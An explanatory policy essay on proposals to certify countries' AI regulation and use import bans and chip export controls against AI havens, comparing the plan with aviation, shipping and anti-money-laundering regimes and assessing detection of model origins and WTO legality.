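# Proposals to certify countries and restrict trade so that AI developers cannot escape regulation by moving

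## The worry about AI havens and the 2023 proposal to certify countries

AI companies can work across borders more easily than governments can regulate across them. A developer can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access to it almost everywhere. If one country imposes strict rules on advanced AI, a developer may move the regulated part of its work to a country with weaker rules and keep serving the same customers. This is called regulatory arbitrage. A country that attracts AI developers or data centres with light regulation is called an AI haven, or a compute haven if what attracts them is the freedom to train large models ("compute" means computing power).

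Since 2023 researchers have proposed using trade restrictions to stop AI developers from escaping regulation by moving to another country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed plan, calls for an international body, which has not been created, to certify whether each country's AI laws and enforcement meet a common standard. Certified countries would then refuse AI products from uncertified ones, deny them advanced chips, or do both.

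Besides individual companies moving to escape regulation, Trager and colleagues fear a "race to the bottom" among states. Suppose two countries both want AI to be safe and both want the industry. If one relaxes its rules while the other keeps strict ones, the first gains firms, and the second still bears much of the risk because models and their effects cross borders. The second country then has a reason to relax its rules too, and both can end up with weaker rules than either wanted.

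A credible threat to move may be enough to start a race to loosen rules, even if no developer moves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for loosening AI rules, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to countries with minimal oversight. In that argument, the risk of havens is a reason to regulate less at home. Trager and colleagues share that fear but conclude that the rules have to be international.

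### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

The best-documented recent case of AI developers choosing a country for its rules concerns access to chips, not safety law. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in April 2025 it moved to restrict even the H20, which the American chipmaker Nvidia sold only there. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that Chinese companies then steadily increased their training abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance were among those training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, typically by leasing capacity from non-Chinese owners. US law allowed this because the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule written to prevent it.

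Smaller firms used the same route. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Host countries have a lot to gain from this business. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), though only part of that serves Chinese customers.

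Some work still stayed in China. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans, trained its models there. Chinese rules also require private data to stay in the country, so a developer that customises a model on a Chinese client's data must do it there.

In November 2026 the United States restricted China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a US licence to serve a firm headquartered in China, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). Within days Malaysia said that its data centres must comply. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip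 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

So developers will train abroad when the rules make it worthwhile, and they can do it quickly. But the hosts depended on chips that another country controlled, so the arrangement was safe only while that country tolerated it.

### Do AI firms move to escape regulation?

Safety rules mostly add cost and delay, unlike a ban on buying chips, which stops a developer from working at all. There is little evidence that AI firms relocate because of safety rules.

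Britain is close to a test case, because its copyright law is stricter about training data than developers take American law to be. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment, reports no known training of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in British data centres. Most such training happens in places like the United States, where developers argue that the "fair use" doctrine lets them copy works without a licence. The location of training matters in court. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, then withdrew a key part of its case because, as Tobitt (2025) reports, it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

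It is harder to say whether copyright law drove the training away. The UK's share of notable AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to around 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. The assessment lists compute availability and energy costs as other possible causes. It also cites a survey in which about one in three British AI start-ups were considering relocation. The main reasons were better funding and a larger market, which over 25% gave, while over 10% cited the regulatory environment.

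More than 300 business leaders in Colorado, which passed a major AI law in 2024, argue that regulatory burdens are pushing companies to relocate, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. But these leaders have an interest in lighter rules, and companies leave a state for many reasons.

Large developers have demonstrably held products back from some markets. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation with which two of the certification plan's authors were affiliated, studied 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that, compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. They found no strong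 evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any, but its provisions on general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the period studied. Unlike moving to a haven, withholding a model leaves the strict country with fewer products but does not evade its rules.

A frontier developer would also struggle to leave the United States for practical reasons. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* considers the chips, staff, money and intellectual property that a company would have to take with it. Moving controlled chips abroad counts as an export, which the president can forbid. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier company would have to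 move millions. A company that abandoned its American hardware would need new chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software, and it would need banks willing to risk their business in the United States.

The weak point is whether the US government would have the political will to stop a frontier developer from leaving. A LessWrong commenter on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* pointed to the data centres being built in the Middle East and the president's willingness to allow chip sales to China. The author took this as weak evidence of a more permissive administration, but replied that chip sales enrich American companies, while the departure of a frontier developer would not. That seems right for a sudden exit, but it is less reassuring about companies gradually building more of their new data centres abroad, although the author expects a backlash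 against that too.

If the argument holds, a small haven is unlikely to attract a leading American developer when the US government opposes the move. The argument does not cover the case where the US government itself accepts weak rules. The chips, staff, capital and a huge domestic market are then already in the lax country, and the obstacles that keep a developer from leaving also keep it out of stricter countries' reach. British copyright law has faced a mild version of this problem. Any scheme against havens therefore has two different targets, a small host that depends on other countries' chips and customers and a great power that has plenty of its own.

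### Four institutions and a missing incentive

In July 2023 Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, surveyed what international bodies might do about advanced AI. The eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics. They sketched four institutions:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks;
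- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to give countries access to cutting-edge systems;
- an AI Safety Project, to gather researchers and computing power for technical safety work.

Only the Governance Organization is directly relevant to havens, and it works only if countries adopt its standards, which a country that profits from lax rules has little reason to do. Ho and colleagues listed "incentivizing participation" among the organisation's main challenges. They mentioned possible inducements, such as technical help, access to AI systems or computing power, and restrictions on imports of AI from uncertified countries. They did not develop any of these into a design, and said it was unclear what arrangements would bring in the groups that matter.

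Trager and colleagues published their design a month later. Robert Trager, Allison Carnegie and Lewis Ho worked on both papers. The second paper had twelve authors, including Owen Larter and Simon Staffell of Microsoft, which builds AI products and runs data centres of the kind the plan would license. The paper does not necessarily represent Microsoft's views. Still, Trager and colleagues observe that firms under strict regulation tend to want the same rules for competitors elsewhere, and Microsoft could expect to be such a firm.

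### How the International AI Organization would work

The proposed certifier, the International AI Organization (IAIO), would oversee civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. The proposal is limited to civilian AI because private companies lead the field and arms control is slow. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says that a few major players could begin without the rest of the world.

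The IAIO and national regulators would write minimum standards with help from industry and academic experts, because a few private organisations hold most of the technical knowledge. The standards would concentrate on threats to public safety, where governments' interests overlap most. Countries could still disagree on matters such as privacy.

The 2023 proposal calls for certifying countries, an approach known as jurisdictional certification and borrowed from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules. Assessors would check whether a country has put the international standards into its law and can reliably enforce them. Countries would keep some freedom over how they meet the standards, and domestic regulators, who are closer to the firms, could respond quickly to violations. If a country lost its certificate, every developer there would lose access to markets, so even careful developers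 would have a reason to lobby for better oversight. The obvious drawback is that a responsible firm can lose access because of its government's failings.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards begin by requiring each country to run three kinds of licensing scheme. The thresholds are examples. FLOP here means the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Licence for | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
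|---|---|---|
| Developing and deploying a frontier model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | The firm describes the training method, data and hardware in advance; the firm or a third party evaluates the risks; the regulator checks that the run used the declared hardware and controls access to the finished model |
| An AI firm | Training above a set amount of compute (no figure) | The firm shows that its systems are secure, follows guidance on sharing models and documents its past compliance |
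| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | The operator accounts for all such chips it buys, refuses computing power to unlicensed firms and projects, and reports customers who train frontier models |

The licences overlap on purpose. A developer that skips its own licence should find that no licensed data centre will serve it.

The Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, can plausibly sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, a thousand of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A data centre just below the third threshold could therefore train a model at the first threshold in a month, and a developer could go further by splitting the work among several small sites. The authors anticipate this and suggest that regulators might measure a centre's total computing speed instead of counting chips, and consider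 how close together the chips are and how fast the links between them run. They also expect the reporting duty to expose split training, but that duty binds only operators large enough to need a licence.

A fixed FLOP threshold would also become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a model of fixed performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so developers could train increasingly capable models below the threshold. Trager and colleagues accept that the threshold would need regular adjustment.

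Many countries have no agency that could run such a system. If their governments asked, IAIO staff would monitor firms there, while the governments remained responsible for imposing penalties. This would spare poorer countries the cost of building and updating an agency, and it might make their oversight more credible. The 2023 proposal quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his inspectors to a lift company because a sign saying that the owner had inspected the lift would be less credible. The service would also prevent would-be havens from using a lack of means as an excuse for not regulating.

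The 2023 proposal leaves the IAIO's legal form open. It could be a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit like the body that manages internet domain names, or a public-private partnership like Gavi, the vaccine alliance. The authors doubt the first option because the permanent members of the Security Council have diverging interests in AI. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, lists as one of the plan's advantages that it needs no treaty. The authors point to the IAEA's board as a possible model for the IAIO's. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology at any given time. A similar rule would give leading AI states a larger say and let membership shift as others catch up, but the remaining countries would still need a voice. The leading states might not join without extra influence,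 and a board they dominate might have little legitimacy elsewhere.

### The firewall around trade secrets

Leading developers, and the governments that host them, do not want foreign officials inspecting their training methods. The plan would therefore keep international staff out of the leading firms. The American regulator would inspect American developers, the Chinese regulator would inspect Chinese ones, and the IAIO would examine the regulators. Trager and colleagues describe the national agencies as a "firewall" that limits what reaches the international body.

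OpenAI's leaders, among others, had proposed an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA that would send its own inspectors into AI facilities and refer violations to the Security Council. The authors expect such inspections to leak knowledge, because a serious safety check requires close access to how a system was made, and they note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. They also consider Security Council referral too political and too slow for AI. Under their plan, national regulators would punish firms, and other countries would use their trade laws to punish states.

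Because of the firewall, the IAIO would have to judge the oversight of the most dangerous systems largely through the agency responsible for that oversight. A government that wanted to shield its national champion would therefore control much of the evidence. When the IAIO inspects firms itself through the monitoring service, there is no firewall. This matters little while the countries that use the service have no frontier developers, but it would matter a good deal if one of them attracted some.

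Trager and colleagues also concede that setting standards may require secret knowledge. A sensible FLOP threshold, for example, may depend on how efficient the best algorithms have become. If a company finds a way to train with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO ought to lower the threshold, but telling the IAIO why could give the discovery to rivals. Regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's test scores and the compute used to train it, without seeing the algorithm, and some standards need no secret knowledge. For standards that do, Trager and colleagues suggest procedures that the IAEA adopted for handling national intelligence after the 1991 Gulf War, such as non-disclosure agreements and private briefings for the director general and a few staff. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining it, though other countries would have less reason to accept it. The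 authors think these measures would ease the problem but probably not remove it.

Certification alone gives a haven no reason to change its laws, so the plan adds two trade conditions. A country admits AI products only if the AI in them comes from certified countries, and it allows exports of advanced AI chips only to certified countries.

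## What aviation, shipping and money-laundering rules show about making access conditional

Governments already restrict access to airports, ports and banks according to how well another country regulates. Trager and colleagues borrow from three such regimes. In each, an international body examines a country's oversight, and others decide how to respond to a bad result.

| Field | Who audits | Who punishes | What a failing country can lose |
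|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency; the United States also makes its own assessments | National aviation regulators | New routes for its airlines, or in some cases all access |
| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency | Port authorities in other countries | Entry to ports; its ships also risk detention |
| Finance | The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, and nine regional counterparts | Other governments, and banks | Its reputation, and easy dealings with foreign banks |

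National authorities can punish a country quickly because they do not need an international vote. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert. But the less a country needs access to the punishing country's market, the weaker the penalty.

### Aviation: what a downgrade forbids

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits each state's oversight of aviation and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses every country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flight codes with American carriers. It judges the country's regulator, not the individual airlines, against ICAO's minimum standards, and puts the country in Category 1 if it meets them or Category 2 if it doesn't.

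Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can bar airlines from operating in the United States if their country fails its safety assessment. Mexico faced milder restrictions when the FAA downgraded it to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American services but could not start new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021). Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation* adds that Mexican airlines could not increase flights on existing routes or switch to larger aircraft. Only some charter operators lost access completely. The NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, told its members that Mexican charter firms without a particular US certificate could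 not fly in until Mexico recovered its rating.

Even this partial penalty appears to have reduced Mexican airlines' market share. Argus Media, a commodities news service, calculated that the three main Mexican airlines held about 27% of the market between Mexico and the United States in the first half of 2023, down from 32% before the downgrade. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, also describes US airlines taking market share. The pandemic was disrupting air travel in those years too, so the downgrade may not explain the whole loss.

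Mexico overhauled its civil aviation law, and the FAA restored the country's Category 1 status in September 2023, 28 months after downgrading it (*Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). The FAA had sent teams of experts several times to help. Mexico's transport ministry then expected about 50 new routes in the short term, according to the airline news service ch-aviation. An earlier downgrade, around 2010, took only about four months to reverse.

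So a freeze on growth was enough to make a large country change its law. Mexico, though, was probably an easy case. A Category 2 rating means a country's laws fall short or its regulator lacks, for example, technical expertise, trained staff or proper inspection procedures. The FAA never published Mexico's exact failings, but nothing suggests Mexico had kept its oversight weak to attract airlines. A country that earns money from weak rules would have to give up that income to comply.

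The penalty also works only if a country has trade with the United States or hopes to gain some. When the FAA downgraded Russia in April 2022, no scheduled flights were running between the two countries, according to AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*, so Russia lost very little. Since 2013 the FAA has dropped inactive countries from its list, those with no flights to the United States, no codeshare agreements for four years and no significant contact with the agency. An AI haven that did not need American customers would similarly have little to lose.

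Trager and colleagues cite aviation's safety record as evidence that such regimes succeed. They report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying became far safer, but the figures cover only two years, the first of them in wartime, and aircraft, engines, navigation and weather forecasting all improved in between. Conditional access also cannot explain the improvement over most of the period, because the FAA's country ratings and ICAO's compulsory audits both date from the 1990s. Trager and colleagues say that national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports jointly produce aviation safety, with ICAO directly responsible for only part of it.

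### Shipping: regulation by the owner's choice

Shipping is closer to the problem of AI havens, because shipowners can choose their regulator. A ship is subject to the law of the country that registers it, and some countries register ships whose owners have no other connection with them, a practice critics call flags of convenience. Panama and Liberia have built two of the world's largest registries this way, and the practice has continued through decades of international shipping rules.

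The IMO audits the countries that register ships, but it cannot punish them. Other countries can refuse entry to a ship or detain it in port. Trager and colleagues quote a warning from the IMO's guidance on maritime security that the economic consequences of falling out of compliance can be "serious and far reaching". The guidance does not measure how often such consequences occur.

Port inspections limit the harm that lax registries can do, but flags of convenience can survive them because inspectors check ships rather than registries. An owner can choose a lax registry and still trade, provided each ship passes inspection when it arrives. A country could in principle treat AI the same way, by testing each foreign model regardless of where it was made. However, testing a model is less dependable than inspecting a ship. Trager and colleagues note that frontier AI's capabilities are potentially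 unpredictable, and their plan relies on oversight during development as well as tests of the finished model.

They also draw on shipping for a way to keep countries from shirking enforcement. A country would receive its AI certificate only if its own law imposed the trade restrictions on uncertified countries. The restrictions would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to exempt a friendly country would have to get the international rules changed. They say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation, but give no figures. They also warn that if a key market left a scheme built this way, others might follow.

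### FATF: good laws and poor results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Experts from several governments review each country and give it 40 ratings for its laws and 11 for what those laws achieve. A country can enter a special review if, for example, it fails on 20 or more of the legal ratings or scores "low" on six or more of the other 11. FATF may then name it publicly. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under FATF's monitoring. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, for which FATF asks governments to require extra checks on transactions or to go further.

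Much of the pressure comes from banks. To make payments abroad, a bank usually needs an account with a foreign bank, known as a correspondent. If a country is listed, correspondents may demand more paperwork from its banks, charge them more or close their accounts. By 2022, FATF had publicly identified over 80 jurisdictions, of which over 60 had made the required changes and left the process (FATF, 2022). That record is impressive, but FATF itself decides when a country has done enough, and some of those countries might have reformed without being listed.

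Trager and colleagues cite a different figure, that 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. FATF's summary uses similar wording, but a chart in the same document shows that the 76% is an average of ratings across the 120 jurisdictions assessed by then. The average jurisdiction had passed on about 30 of the 40 recommendations, and could pass with minor shortcomings, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of countries met all 40.

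The figure also covers only laws and regulations. The same jurisdictions earned good ratings for results only 21% of the time, or on roughly two of the 11 goals.

| Group | Good ratings for laws | Good ratings for results |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 assessed jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |

Anonymous shell companies are a common means of laundering money. About half of the jurisdictions FATF assessed (52%) had adequate laws on identifying who owns companies and trusts, but only 9% were substantially effective at applying them. Just 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively, and 97% were rated low or moderate for how well those businesses prevented money laundering. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach. Timing explains part of the gap between laws and results, because FATF updated the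 legal ratings as countries passed new laws but did not update the ratings for results after the original review. The gap is so wide, though, that timing probably doesn't explain all of it.

The prospect of a review also seems to prompt countries to act, though often too late to change anything before the reviewers arrive. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished assessing their money-laundering risks within the year before the reviewers' visit.

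An AI certifier would face the same difficulty. A country could copy a model licensing law within months and then never refuse a licence. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO, the certifying body in their plan, should judge outcomes as FATF does. Yet they acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, and AI safety would be harder still. Reviewers of money-laundering rules can at least count prosecutions and confiscated assets. If the aim is to prevent rare disasters, a negligent AI regulator may look just like a good one until something goes wrong.

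### Do treaties work better with trade penalties?

For broader support, Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They take it to show that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

The study pooled existing research on whether treaties work. Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. About 82 of them gave enough detail to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier. The researchers converted the results to a common statistical scale and compared six policy areas.

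Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises findings that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Among these other treaties, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

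These findings come from a small number of treaties. The study covered 20 trade and finance treaties, nine of which had enforcement mechanisms, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Of the 33 treaties on other subjects, only two had such mechanisms, and both were environmental treaties. The case for adding enforcement to a treaty outside trade and finance therefore rests on comparing those two with the 31 that had none.

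An AI safety agreement backed by trade restrictions would belong with those two, because its purpose would be safety rather than trade. The success of trade treaties is weaker support than it seems. They worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, perhaps because countries had already agreed to something that benefited them. Economists also disagree about how much the biggest ones achieved. Hicks and a co-author cite recent research finding that the tariff agreements of the post-war world trading system did not increase overall trade between their members, although other estimates show an increase.

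The study also does not directly test the arrangement Trager and colleagues propose. Poirier describes enforcement as a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. The FAA's downgrades, port detentions and banks' reactions to a FATF listing come from national authorities and private firms, and the G7 governments set up FATF without a treaty. However, treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects, possibly because big negotiations weaken the terms. This finding favours starting with a small group, as the AI plan allows.

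### What changes when the product is software

Aircraft must land and ships must dock on every trip, so the authorities know where to find them, and a country that loses its good standing can quickly lose access. Control can also extend to things that are not physical, such as bank payments. Money in an account exists only in the records of regulated banks, so a payment cannot reach its destination unless one of them agrees to handle it.

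AI sold as an online service is fairly similar to banking. The model stays on the developer's servers and the customer pays for continued use. A government can order companies in its territory to stop buying the service and banks to stop handling the payments. The developer would then find it hard to keep large business customers, though individuals might still find a way to connect.

A freeze like the one on Mexico, applied to new AI products, would hurt developers sooner than it hurts airlines, because airlines can operate for years on existing routes, while AI developers replace their models within months. But models already on sale would stay on sale, including any whose dangers had led the country to lose its certificate.

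Copied models are much harder to control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it without needing anything more from the developer or its government. Withdrawing a country's certificate would not remove the copies already in use. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so many people and firms could do so. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export control systems will have to evolve to deal with it. Until they do, a haven could lose every large customer abroad while its models kept spreading there as free downloads.

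## Refusing AI products from uncertified countries

Member countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries in order to cut off a haven's revenue. Trager and colleagues word this ban in several ways. One version covers AI products with any uncertified country in their supply chains. Another covers all goods whose supply chains embody AI from such countries, which would include a car with driving software from a haven. The broadest version requires certified training for any AI involved in developing a product. A member would then have to refuse an ordinary chair if its designer had used a haven's model, which no inspection of the chair could reveal. A regulator could plausibly enforce the ban only for products that contain or run a model.

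### Making each member impose the ban

In the basic version, each government decides whether to impose the ban. A government that imposes it deprives its own companies of a supplier and starts a dispute with another country, while all other countries share the safety benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to leave enforcement to the others, which is a free-rider problem.

The stronger version, borrowed from shipping, would require a country to ban AI products from uncertified countries in its own law, after some lead time, in order to be certified itself. A government that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk its own developers' access to every member market. Trager and colleagues say that this reverses the free-rider logic "to some extent", because governments would have to organise to avoid enforcement rather than to carry it out.

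If a member ignores the ban on AI products from uncertified countries, someone still has to withdraw its certificate, and the other members have to act on the withdrawal. They could easily do this to a small country, but if the offender is a large market, each will hope that another acts first. A member could also pass the ban and never enforce it, as many countries do with laws against money laundering.

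The stronger version would also be harder to launch because its founders would need more political will. Trager and colleagues see one advantage for the founders, whose leaders could tell voters it was a serious attempt to solve the problem.

Trager and colleagues worry more about a key market leaving. If the United States left, it would lose its certificate, and the remaining members would have to refuse American AI, including most of the world's best models. Some would rather leave too, or insist on an exemption, and each departure would make the next one easier. The researchers think such a cascade could reduce the agreement to its weaker version, if it survived at all, and that the exit of a few key markets might be enough to start one.

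### When would moving pay? An invented example

Suppose a developer makes a worldwide profit of 100, including 60 from countries that enforce the ban. Moving to a haven would save it 10 in compliance costs. But if those countries always detect its products, moving would also lose it the 60, so it stays where it is.

If detection is uncertain, the expected loss is 60 multiplied by the chance of being caught. Moving then pays if that chance is below one in six. If detection is certain but fewer countries take part, moving pays once they supply under 10% of the profit. The two weaknesses also multiply each other:

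| Share of profit from participating markets | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Does moving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Certain | 60 | No |
| 60% | One in two | 30 | No |
| 60% | One in ten | 6 | Yes |
| 15%, after a large market leaves | Certain | 15 | No |
| 15%, after a large market leaves | One in two | 7.5 | Yes |

The one-in-six threshold applies if regulators have only one chance to catch a developer. If they check every year and keep out any developer they catch, an annual detection chance of roughly one in thirty would be enough to make moving unprofitable over ten years.

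The ban looks like a strong deterrent on these numbers because the saving of 10 assumes that strict rules only add costs. If the home regulator refuses to license a model at all, the developer earns nothing from that model by staying and 40 by moving, even if every member enforces the ban perfectly. The ban can therefore discourage a company from moving to avoid compliance costs, but it is much weaker against a company whose product the strict countries would never allow, which is the more dangerous case.

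### Can a regulator tell which model is inside a product?

A well-known developer that sells under its own name cannot avoid detection for long, although it may be hard to prove where it trained a model, as Getty found in its case against Stability AI. Products that other companies build on a model from an uncertified country are a bigger problem for enforcement.

A recent American investigation shows how hard such models can be to trace. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees reported on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They focused on Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The companies chose Chinese models because the models were cheap, good and easy to customise. The report does not show that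 China is a haven in the sense used here, but a regulator would have to trace a haven's models in the same way.

The chairmen's report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), finds that much of this use is hard to track. A company can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 on a model from China's Moonshot, and this became public only after an outside developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

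Even after the discovery, it is unclear how to classify Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that the Moonshot model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished product, and Cursor's own training for the rest. A rule that allows only certified countries in the supply chain would still exclude Composer 2. A more lenient rule would need a threshold, which would give developers a reason to do just enough extra training to meet it.

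Researchers can sometimes identify a model from its answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for multiple-choice questions that a known model gets wrong in an unusual way. The model must favour the same wrong option by a clear margin, however the options are ordered, and unrelated models must seldom pick it. The examiner then puts these questions to the suspect product. A model derived from the known one tends to repeat its mistakes. In one demonstration with 40 questions, a derived model gave the same answer as the original on 39, and a separate model did so on 10.

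In tests on 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. That detection rate is far above the one in six needed to deter the hypothetical developer. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider is not trying to evade the test, and a company facing a ban would try. It could learn to recognise the test's questions and change its answers. The examiner also needs detailed access to the original model, which is easy to get for an open-weight model but not for a closed one in an uncooperative haven.

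False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 products and 50 of them contain a banned model. At the same rates, the test would correctly flag about 44 products and wrongly flag about 10 others. It would wrongly flag more if the regulator had to check each product against many banned models. A regulator could use such a test to decide whom to inspect, but it is hardly accurate enough to justify banning a product.

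Inspection is more promising. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which proposes another such test, notes that methods relying on outputs alone are less reliable than those with full access to the model. A government can demand that access from companies on its own territory and require them to keep records. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models behind a product and their origins. Trager and colleagues point to a similar practice in forestry, which suits goods whose origin is not visible: certified companies trade certified wood only among themselves, and auditors follow it along the chain.

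All three companies in the House inquiry handed over documents and briefed the investigators, which is somewhat encouraging. However, they were using Chinese models legally, so they had less to hide than a company breaking a ban would. Large firms with lawyers and reputations to protect would probably comply, but small firms and those based abroad would be harder to check.

### Free models and lost sales

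The import condition is weaker against open-weight models, even when regulators can identify them, because it punishes developers through lost sales. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. According to IANS, both companies told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. If the United States banned these models, both companies would have to replace them, but the developers would lose no payments from either.

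Some developers hope to earn money from their open models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A ban would threaten income from those agreements and stop developers from selling access to the same models on their own servers. Developers in a haven could still rely on customers elsewhere or on state support, which the committee says sustains leading Chinese developers through heavy losses.

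This would matter less if open-weight models were far behind the best ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Most other major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind. The true gap could be larger, because the developers of closed models may have reached those scores earlier in private.

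A lag of a few months gives regulators little time. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users could remove Zhipu's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so they have an interest in citing a frightening example. But an import ban on models from any country binds companies that obey the law, while a criminal who has already downloaded a model can ignore it.

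The country where a model is made can do more because it can stop the model's release. China may be moving toward doing this. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy of allowing the free release of basic models, reviewing the security of frontier models, and keeping the most sensitive ones in the country. A haven would have little reason to adopt such a policy unless it stood to lose more than its sales in member countries.

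### Would the ban be legal?

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit discrimination against other members' goods and services. Trager and colleagues argue that the import condition is compatible with these agreements. Governments may take measures necessary to protect life and health, provided the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as a disguised restriction on trade. Separate exceptions cover essential security interests. The WTO's rules on technical barriers also favour regulations based on international standards, which an International AI Organization could supply.

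The ban may have to pass a "necessity test", which the WTO has developed in disputes such as those over South Korean beef rules and American restrictions on online gambling. It considers four things:

1. how important the public interest behind the measure is;
2. how much the measure contributes to its goal;
3. how far it restricts trade;
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

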